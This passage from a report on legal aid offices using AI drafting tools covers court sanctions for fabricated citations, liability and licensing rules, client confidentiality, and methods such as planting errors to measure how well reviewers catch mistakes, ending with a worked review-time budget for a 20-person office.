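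### Four signatures and six invented cases

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, lawyers for both sides filed briefs written with AI. The briefs cited six cases that did not exist. Four lawyers had a duty to check and none did, so the case is a useful test of what that duty can achieve.

According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a partner in a Texas firm who represented the city filed four invented citations without looking them up. Her firm had recently acquired AI software for legal research, and the firm's policy required lawyers to verify the results independently. Most of the professional courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. The judge also found that she knew the software had not been designed to cover Mississippi law.

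On the other side, a lawyer practising alone used an AI drafting program and had no policy. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the briefs. One had discussed the drafts but never checked the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and did not know these briefs were being prepared.

In June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two who had written the briefs from her district for two years. She fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each and reported them to their regulators, but did not penalise any firm. The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers. A legal aid client in that position might find nobody willing to take the case.

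The Texas partner had a legal duty, a firm policy and training, but she still did not look up four cases. A similar failure happened in *Johnson v. Dunn*. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* reports that the firm had required written approval and independent verification since June 2023, yet a partner filed citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

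The duty may still make some lawyers check, since court records show those who failed to check but not those who looked up a citation for fear of a sanction. But the threat doesn't stop everyone. Two months after apologising to the judge at the *Withers* hearing, the lawyer who practised alone filed two documents with invented authorities in another court. A filing system that blocked a brief until every citation matched a legal database could have stopped both sides without relying on the lawyers to remember to check.

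The Texas partner also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were invented. The judge did not count this in her favor, agreeing with the Alabama court that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who feel sure of the law to skip checking.

### When no lawyer signs

If the wrong deadline came from a trained adviser or a chatbot, there might be no lawyer to discipline. The law on who may give legal advice differs sharply between countries. England and Wales reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people. Anyone may give general legal advice, except in a few regulated areas such as immigration. A tenant can therefore legally get her deadline from a Citizens Advice volunteer or a chatbot. If the date is wrong, her remedy is probably a negligence claim against the organisation.

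In much of the United States, the same volunteer could be committing the unauthorised practice of law unless she worked under a lawyer, as the paralegals who use HANA do. Some states have made exceptions. Since 2022, Alaska has allowed people trained and supervised by its main legal aid organisation to give limited legal help. In New York, the non-profit Upsolve went to court so that trained volunteers could advise people sued for debt. A federal judge stopped the state from prosecuting them in 2022, but in September 2025 an appeals court set that order aside and told the judge to reconsider under a less demanding legal test.

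Rules written for people do not fit software well. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that the program *Quicken Family Lawyer* was practising law. The state legislature responded by exempting software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer. That exemption made sense for a program that filled in standard forms, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that takes a tenant's full account of her situation and then tells her she has a ten-day deadline.

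A disclaimer may not protect the organisation that runs the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was small, and the passenger was a paying customer, so a court might treat a free legal information service differently. But an office would be unwise to assume that it isn't responsible for its chatbot's replies.

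### Permission in advance or liability afterwards

Utah has gone further than any other American state in letting providers without a law licence offer legal help. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved providers may do things the ordinary rules forbid, and it is due to run until August 2027. Providers report complaints and data to a regulator, which watches for customers who get a wrong legal result, fail to use their rights or buy a service they don't need. Our tenant's missed deadline would count as a failure to use her rights, whether or not anyone had checked the letter.

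In June 2024, a working group of Minnesota's state bar recommended a similar sandbox for AI services that help people without lawyers, according to Texas Bar Practice's *AI and Access to Justice*. The recommendation doesn't change the law, so a provider that relied on it alone could still face prosecution.

In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter to the small claims court. It takes no step without the client's approval and may not propose case law, because the SRA thought the risk of hallucination there was high. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. If Garfield gets a deadline wrong, the client knows whom to complain to and can expect money to be available for compensation. But Garfield's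 clients are creditors, and people who need legal aid are more likely to be the debtors it pursues.

Others want to make chatbot providers pay for the harm they cause. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give. The operator could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill had not become law by early 2026. As introduced, it would cover the organisation that deploys the chatbot but not a developer that only licenses the technology to it. A legal aid office that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model would therefore be liable for it, as OpenAI would be for ChatGPT.

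In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a settled claim and swamp the insurer with filings. Even if Nippon Life won, the ruling might do little for a tenant whom a chatbot had misled about her own case, because the plaintiff here is the user's opponent.

Consumer law can already hold some providers answerable. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Such orders penalise false promises, so they would not help a user who got a wrong answer from a provider that had promised nothing.

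For legal aid, authorisation in advance looks more useful than liability alone. Like a sanction, a lawsuit comes after the tenant has lost her home, and few tenants could afford to bring one. Heavy liability might also force free local chatbots to close, while a company as large as OpenAI could absorb the cost. But authorisation without any liability would leave injured users without compensation, so Garfield's combination of limited tasks, named people and compulsory insurance is the best model of those above.

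### What may go into the tool

The paralegal who drafted our tenant's letter probably typed facts about the case into the AI tool. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting such information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the client agreement is not enough, because the client has to understand the risk.

The Upper Tribunal took a stricter view when an immigration adviser told it he had used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise Home Office decisions. The judges said uploading confidential documents to such a tool puts them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep communications with her lawyer secret. They considered closed tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, free of these risks.

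That description is too simple, because a conversation with ChatGPT does not normally appear on the internet, although the company stores it and may use it for training, depending on the account and its settings. Copilot's consumer and business versions also have different terms. An office should check the contract for who can read the text, how long the company keeps it and whether it trains models on it. English offices should still follow the ruling, since a breach can lead to a referral to the regulator. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* notes that many less well-funded firms use free online tools, so this matters especially for small organisations.

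Removing the client's name helps but may not be enough. A story that describes a mother of five in a particular building and includes the date of her hearing could identify her to anyone who knows the area.

Clients also talk to chatbots on their own. Before calling the office, our tenant might have told one that she stopped paying rent because she lost her job, and that the mould in her flat came later. If she now argues that she withheld rent because of the mould, her landlord would want to use that conversation against her.

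American trial courts differed in February 2026 on whether a person's conversations with an AI tool are legally protected. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality, and that the defendant had used Claude without his lawyers' direction. The lack of direction also put the conversations outside the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The judge left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude.

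In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result for a woman representing herself. The judge treated her ChatGPT material as her own work product and ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not disclose her work to her opponent. The two decisions are compatible because one litigant had lawyers and the other was acting as her own. But together they could give a tenant less protection once she has a lawyer than she had on her own. Neither decision binds other courts. For now, the safest course is for an office to warn new clients at the first call not to discuss their case with a public chatbot unless their lawyer asks them to.

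### Who ends up with the blame

These rules reflect a worry that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which automation had given them little practice in doing. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots.

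The volunteer with forty letters to approve is in a similar position. She didn't choose the software, set the number of letters or decide which documents she would see. If one letter contains a wrong deadline, her approval is the easiest failure to find, and the manager and supplier may never have to explain their own failures.

Defenders of the signature can fairly reply that it gives the client and the court one known person who cannot blame the machine. Without it, our tenant could face a paralegal who trusted the tool, an office that trusted the supplier and a supplier that promised nothing in its terms. A signature also gives an employed lawyer some power, because she has a strong reason to refuse to send a letter she will be answerable for until she has had time to read it.

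The signer should answer for a mistake only if she could have found and stopped it with the time, papers and authority she had. The Texas partner in *Withers* should answer for hers because she chose to rely on a tool whose limits she knew, and she could have looked up the four cases in minutes. The volunteer could not have found and stopped the mistake in the letter, so the manager who arranged her work should answer for it. If the supplier had replaced a correct court rule with an old one in an update without telling anyone, it should bear much of the cost.

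The paralegal in *Ayinde* came close to being a crumple zone. The first judge believed she had written the reply about "cosmetic errors", because it went out under her name. The High Court cleared her completely, but only after the client gave up his privilege and the judges could read the office's emails and notes of phone calls. An office that records who drafted, checked and approved each letter protects its junior staff as well as its clients.

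A tenant who writes her own defence with ChatGPT has no manager or supervisor to share the responsibility. It is fair to hold her responsible for citing a case she never looked up, if the court has told her how to look cases up. But if she and the chatbot both leave out a possible defence, she is the one who loses her home, even though she can't fairly be blamed for the omission. That is the strongest argument for making companies that offer legal help to the public bear some of the loss.

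## What must legal aid organisations and their funders put in place?

A legal aid office can provide most everyday safeguards itself, including time for reviewers and a person with the power to switch a tool off. But on its own, it can't measure very well how often a tool fails, or protect its reviewers' time from a funder who treats every hour saved as spare capacity.

### Rules that assume missing evidence

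Under New York's model rule on court papers, people who use AI should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, read the rules, ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials that apply in the state. He found repeated calls for error rates and independent tests, but no adequate body of such evidence for generative AI. In 2026, the state bar's AI committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security".

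Williams argues that institutions have substituted procedures for the missing evidence. Policies require staff to verify the output, but don't specify how much checking a given tool and task need. Training courses teach lawyers that they must know a tool's limits, but the teachers can't tell them what those limits are, and outside specialists have no better evidence. Policies are easy to audit, so they can make an office look careful when it isn't, as the firm in *Withers* found when a partner ignored its verification policy.

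Small organisations are left to measure how well AI tools work. The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) includes a playbook that advises each legal aid provider to establish baseline error rates before launching a tool. At the hearing that informed the report, the general counsel of a New York legal aid group listed seven questions about AI, including how well it can conduct intake. He thought "the legal services community as a whole" needed to answer them.

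Williams wants researchers to build a shared testing system. It would report failure rates for each task, because a tool that summarises short documents well may still draft arguments badly. Public test sets with reference answers would let offices compare products, and a test kit would let them run the same tests on their own files without exposing client data or hiring a data scientist. Each result would include the tool's version, the type of document and the jurisdiction, so that nobody applies a result from clean typed text to a 500-page scan. Someone would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the law changed, because even an unchanged tool can give outdated answers after a legislature amends a statute.

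Existing test sets don't meet these requirements. LegalBench, the best known, contains 162 tasks, such as identifying the type of a contract clause. It measures whether a model can do particular kinds of legal reasoning, but a legal aid office needs to know how often a finished letter will be wrong.

Williams finds good evidence in only one area of legal technology, electronic discovery, where software picks out the relevant documents from the large collections involved in big lawsuits. Lawyers label a sample by hand, and researchers use it to calculate how many relevant documents the software found. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Computing researchers designed the tests, and lawyers supplied the legal knowledge. A letter to a tenant is harder to test because deciding what it should contain can take as long as writing it.

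### Is a rough local test better than waiting?

Williams objects to legal aid offices running their own tests of AI tools because the tests are small and every office does them differently, so nobody can combine the results. An office could reasonably reply that a rough test is better than nothing, since legal aid workers already use these tools and tenants facing eviction can't wait for a research programme.

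Both sides have a point, because a small test is much better at ruling a tool out than at showing it is safe. Suppose an office checks 50 draft letters and finds serious mistakes in four. Its best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. If it had found serious mistakes in 20 of the 50, it would have had enough evidence to drop the tool.

If ten offices each check 50 letters in the same way and find 40 mistakes in total, the plausible range for the error rate narrows to about 6% to 11%. The offices would need to use the same version of the tool for the same kind of letter, and agree on what counts as a serious mistake. Williams's proposed test kit also depends on local testing, since he doubts that any public test set will match most offices' cases. An office can therefore start now, as long as it records its results in a form that others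 can use.

The playbook's one-page form for pilots is a starting point. On it, the office writes down the proposed use, the sensitivity of the data, the source documents, the reviewer, the measures of success, and a review date 30 to 60 days away. If the office also recorded the tool's version and listed every mistake by type, another office could learn from the pilot.

### What to settle before launch

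An approved list sets out what staff may do with AI. The New York State Bar Association suggests sorting tools into approved, restricted and prohibited. Staff might, for example, be allowed to use a restricted tool only without client data. Listing uses rather than tools would be safer, because the same product may be fine for simplifying a leaflet but unsafe for finding a filing deadline. New York's court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but Williams points out that approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

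An office might need a day to write the list and an hour or two a month to keep it current. An anonymous staff survey can show whether people follow it. When the state bar surveyed legal services staff in early 2025, ChatGPT was by far the most common tool among those using generative AI, and very few used products made for lawyers. An office that bans ChatGPT without offering an alternative may stop hearing about its use. Staff also need training. Two-thirds of the 206 respondents wanted it, and they preferred material they could use on demand. Such material costs less than the personal help that improved people's experience in Chien and Kim's pilot, but it may help less.

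The supplier's contract determines what happens to client data. The playbook recommends business versions of AI tools that keep no data and separate each customer's information from everyone else's. The office should also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, time to test the new version before the old one is withdrawn, and the right to publish its test results. Without that right, it might find a serious fault and be unable to warn other offices.

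Offices need notice of changes because they often don't know which model they are using. The type of model is disclosed for only 13 of the 45 British tools in Sargeant's review. According to Williams, a model's performance can also change while its version name stays the same. Running a short list of questions every month, like the list for Alaska's chatbot, could reveal changes the supplier hasn't announced.

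Negotiating these terms takes several hours of a lawyer's time, and a large supplier has little reason to bargain with a 20-person charity. A network that buys for 50 offices would have more influence.

### Who keeps the time saved?

Reviewers need scheduled hours reserved for checking letters. This safeguard is expensive, since checking twenty letters at 20 minutes each takes almost seven hours. If the office limited the number of letters each reviewer checks per day, a backlog would delay routine letters instead of shortening every check. The office can compare how long reviewers spend on each letter in quiet and busy weeks to see whether they really have the time.

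The best evidence on what happens to the time AI saves comes from social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI tools that record social workers' conversations and write up the notes. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which specialises in social care law.

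Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some skimmed each AI-written note for two minutes before pasting it into the official record, and others checked line by line and saved no time. One note contained made-up signs of suicidal thinking, which the social worker caught. None of the interviewees thought that such mistakes remained in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records.

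Most of the social workers felt they had kept the time they saved. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's associate directors, reports that a team leader thought this could change, for example through larger caseloads or quicker appointments. CASCAIDr's summary of the study lists "managerial demands" among the things that can turn saved time into more work. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said in the webinar that some other areas had seen the saved time as a chance to give staff more cases.

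This is weak evidence that caseloads have risen, but councils have an incentive to raise them. They adopted the tools under severe financial pressure, and Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that most of their evaluations focus on measures such as time saved or cases handled. Careful checking improves neither of these, so a manager judged on them has little reason to protect it.

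Morgan decided against adding cases. Before his council adopted AI, its frontline children and families staff worked an average of nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. In a pilot with a different team, which protects vulnerable adults, staff saved up to nine hours a week on paperwork. If the children's staff saved as much, that might only eliminate their overtime, leaving no time for new cases. A legal aid manager should therefore find out how many hours staff work, including unpaid ones, before deciding how much time AI has freed.

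Parker argues that when AI saves time, services should protect that time for reviewing instead of treating it as an efficiency gain. Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* makes a related point about AI-written medical notes, that the benefit of spending less time on documentation depends on how staff use the time saved.

Legal aid offices have a strong reason to use the time AI saves to take more cases, because they turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help. Keeping all of that time for staff would be hard to defend while tenants go without a lawyer. But an office should subtract the time needed to check the AI's work before it calculates how many more tenants it can help.

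### Planting mistakes on purpose

An office can find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch by deliberately adding mistakes to some drafts. Airports test their security screeners in the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In a legal aid office, a senior lawyer could change a deadline or delete a defence in an ordinary draft and put it in a reviewer's queue. The office has to keep a register of the altered drafts and set up its software so that none can be sent out, even if a reviewer approves one.

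The results also give an estimate of how many real mistakes reached clients:

**Real mistakes missed = (real mistakes caught ÷ share of planted mistakes caught) − real mistakes caught**

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted mistakes (60%) and 24 real ones over the same period. The drafts probably contained about 40 real mistakes (24 ÷ 0.6), so she probably missed about 16. With only 30 planted mistakes, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%, and she could have missed between about 7 and 35 real ones. The office would need several rounds of this test to get a reliable figure.

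This estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. The best source of planted mistakes is the office's own past mistakes, such as wrong deadlines, missing defences and real cases cited for the wrong point. The office should report the results for each type of mistake separately, because an average can hide how few omissions a reviewer catches.

Planted mistakes can show whether a sharp fall in a reviewer's corrections means the tool has improved or she has stopped reading carefully. Planting them regularly might also keep her alert, because she would no longer go months without seeing a mistake.

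An office that tests only whether reviewers catch planted mistakes may teach them to reject anything unfamiliar. Its tests should therefore also include sound drafts with unusual but valid defences, and it should count how often reviewers delete those defences. Staff should know that the office plants mistakes, but not when. Managers should use the results to change workloads and improve the tool. If they punish reviewers for low scores, reviewers will probably spend their time looking for the planted mistakes.

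The playbook suggests something similar for training: "hallucination traps" that teach staff to spot and fix errors. These are cheaper, but someone taking a training module knows that she is supposed to find a mistake, so her score may be a poor measure of how she checks her thirtieth letter of the day.

Planted errors can also test software that checks citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whose work Williams describes, inserted errors into legal briefs and ran several detection systems on them. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A reviewer who checked every warning would waste much of the time the system was meant to save.

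The state bar's own report shows how easily small errors survive review. It was drafted with Microsoft Copilot, and it states that people oversaw the work throughout. Yet it gives the length of a survey that ran from 3 February to 9 April 2025 as 75 days, when it was 66, and prints the same passage about court policy twice. Either a person or Copilot could have made these errors. They harm nobody, but a tenant could lose her case if a letter to her miscounted the days.

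### Checking letters that have already gone out

Planted mistakes test the reviewer, but an office also needs to check the quality of its finished letters. Each week, a second lawyer could pick a few letters at random and, before reading each one, work out from the client's papers what it should contain. This might take 45 minutes a letter, but it could reveal a defence that both the tool and the first reviewer missed. The office also has these clients' addresses, so unlike the operator of an anonymous chatbot, it can contact them to correct a mistake.

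Lawyers may disagree about what counts as a mistake, so two of them should occasionally check the same ten letters separately. If they disagree about which letters contain mistakes, the office's error rate depends too much on who checks.

### When a mistake gets through

To trace a mistake, the office needs a log of what the adviser typed, the passages the tool found, the tool's version and draft, and the reviewer's changes. Software can record most of this automatically. Protecting the log takes more work, because it contains clients' confidential information. According to Williams, at least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material, but an office should still limit who can read its logs and decide when to delete them. To test the log, a manager can pick an old letter and ask a colleague to reconstruct how the office produced it.

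An incident report adds what went wrong, whom it affected and what the office changed. Staff should report near misses too. Because the social workers noticed mistakes in colleagues' records but not in their own, people need a way to report a mistake without getting a colleague into trouble. An office that receives no reports for a year should suspect that staff aren't reporting mistakes. It is a better sign when staff find most mistakes before clients do.

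One named person, with a deputy, should be able to switch a tool off without asking permission. New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running for almost two years after journalists exposed its illegal advice. A supervising lawyer is a better choice than the manager who won the grant for the tool and has to report its success. Staff will have to go back to writing letters by hand when the tool is switched off, so the office should keep its old templates and run a drill once a year, timing how long it takes from the first report of a problem until nobody is using the tool.

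Clients should know when software has drafted their letter or sorted their request, whether a person checked the result, and how to reach someone. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) examines public attitudes to these tools in social care. In the experiment that Meers presented at CELCIS, 1,127 carers each read one of three accounts of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote the notes and the social worker checked them. The third described the same tool but did not mention any check.

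The carers rated the version without a check much lower on almost every measure. They considered the checked AI notes more transparent than handwritten notes and more likely to provide enough information for a fair decision, but rated them worse on some other measures, including privacy and whether the process treated the client as a person. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, merely mentioning a human check made people more accepting, so an office should test its reviewers before telling clients that a lawyer checks every letter.

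Giving clients a way to reach a person can be the most expensive safeguard because it requires staff to answer the phone. A New York City Bar task force on AI and disability, whose recommendations the state bar reproduces, says human alternatives should match the AI service in convenience, cost and timeliness. An office can test its human alternative by having a colleague pose as a client, call in the languages its clients speak, and time the wait for a person.

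### Who can supply what

Each safeguard works better with help from outside the office.

| Safeguard | What the office can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Write the list and check that staff follow it | Error rates for each task |
| Contract terms | Refuse tools that keep client data | Joint purchasing through a network or funder |
| Reviewers' time | Schedule the hours and limit daily letters | Grants that pay for checking |
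| Planted mistakes | Run the tests and keep the register | A shared collection of realistic mistakes |
| Sampling of sent letters | Choose letters at random and correct mistakes | Second readers, including volunteer lawyers |
| Logs and incident reports | Record what happened and fix the cause | A shared incident register |
| Power to switch off | Name a person and a deputy | Prompt warnings from suppliers and other offices |
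| Notice and a route to a human | Write the notice and answer the phone | Money for staff and minimum standards from regulators |

Stanford's Legal Design Lab already works with legal aid groups and could help run shared tests. The lab also helps build tools, so somebody else should test those. Another candidate is the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American courts. Its experts told the state bar's hearing that AI tools need independent testing. Bar associations could recruit housing and benefits lawyers to write the reference answers, and commercial firms could donate reviewers, as K&L Gates does for LIA in North Carolina. The organisers should keep some questions secret so suppliers can't train their models on the answers.

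Williams leaves open who would update the reference answers when the law changes, and who would decide when lawyers disagree about them. This work may be the most expensive part of the system, because it needs experienced lawyers every year. It is also the part a university project is most likely to neglect when its grant ends.

The Legal Services Corporation could fund a shared testing team. If 130 of the organisations it supports each spent 200 hours a year testing similar tools, they would use 26,000 hours in total, or about 15 full-time posts. A shared team costing $1.5 million a year would take less than 0.3% of the Corporation's $540 million budget. These figures are illustrative. The White House has proposed closing the Corporation, so the team would be safer with several funders.

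Funders also have good reason to ask for evaluation results. Sargeant found public evaluations for only seven of the 45 British tools, and none for 22 of the 27 already in live use. Three of those evaluations came from government bodies assessing government tools, and a supplier commissioned a fourth. Some organisations may have tested their tools privately, but others can't learn from unpublished results.

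A grant for an AI tool could cover checking and testing, and require the office to publish the results even if it abandons the tool. For larger projects, the funder could also pay researchers to follow clients until their cases end and measure the effects on them, which none of the UK studies in Sargeant's review had done. The funder and the office could agree in writing how the office will use any time it saves. The state bar advises legal aid organisations to resist pressure to "do more with less staff", but an office can't resist for long if the pressure comes from its funder.

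Funders should be careful about setting targets. An office that checks its letters thoroughly will report more mistakes than one that barely checks them, so a target for low error rates would penalise offices for finding and reporting mistakes. A target for catching planted mistakes would tempt offices to plant easy ones. Rewarding heavy use of a tool is also a poor idea, because staff may use it every day without any client getting better help. Yet in a 2025 survey commissioned by Harvey, which sells legal AI, 83% of the participating organisations used adoption rates to measure the tool's value, according to Sargeant.

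Extra conditions could also prevent small offices from using AI. Kristen Sonday of Paladin, a company that connects volunteer lawyers with clients, warned the state bar of a "two-tiered system" in which well-funded organisations grow much faster than the rest. A funder could require only a short log and a small sample from an office with five staff, and could supply the test materials itself.

Regulators can act where an office's contract gives it too little power. They could require suppliers to disclose model changes and report serious failures. They could also rule out certain uses, as New York's court system did for judges and court staff when it declared general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants local councils to list their AI tools in a public register that central government already uses. It also proposes a national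 centre to evaluate AI in public services.

### A review budget for a 20-person office

A hypothetical office illustrates how much of the time saved by AI these safeguards might take up. Its 20 staff each work 1,610 hours a year (35 hours a week for 46 weeks). Together they send 4,000 letters a year of the kind described earlier. Each letter takes 60 minutes by hand and an average of 42 minutes with AI, including 20 minutes of checking, so the office saves 1,200 hours a year before subtracting the time spent on the following work.

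| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | 120 drafts, with 15 minutes to prepare and 20 to review each | 70 |
| Second check of sent letters | 200 letters at 45 minutes each | 150 |
| Retesting after changes to the model or the law | Four rounds of 90 questions at 10 minutes each | 60 |
| Logs and incident reports | About an hour a week | 50 |
| Approved list, contracts and switch-off drill | About a week's work | 40 |
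| Training | Six hours for each member of staff | 120 |
| Upkeep of the tool and its sources | The figure used earlier | 200 |
| Total | | 690 |

The office keeps 510 of the 1,200 hours, enough to write about 730 more letters a year, an increase of 18%. Software fees and the staff who answer clients' calls would cost extra. If ten offices equally shared the work of preparing planted mistakes, retesting the tool and maintaining it, this office would spend about 430 hours and keep about 770.

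Suppose the manager looks only at the 1,200 hours saved and asks for 1,700 more letters. Writing them uses up all the saved time, so the 690 hours for safeguards must come from elsewhere. If staff take those hours from checking, the checking time for each letter falls from 20 minutes to about 13. If they skip the safeguards, they can still check each letter for 20 minutes, but the office won't know how many mistakes they catch.

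A budget cut could do more damage. If a funder removed one post because the office now has AI, the office would lose 1,610 hours a year, more than three times the 510 it had gained.
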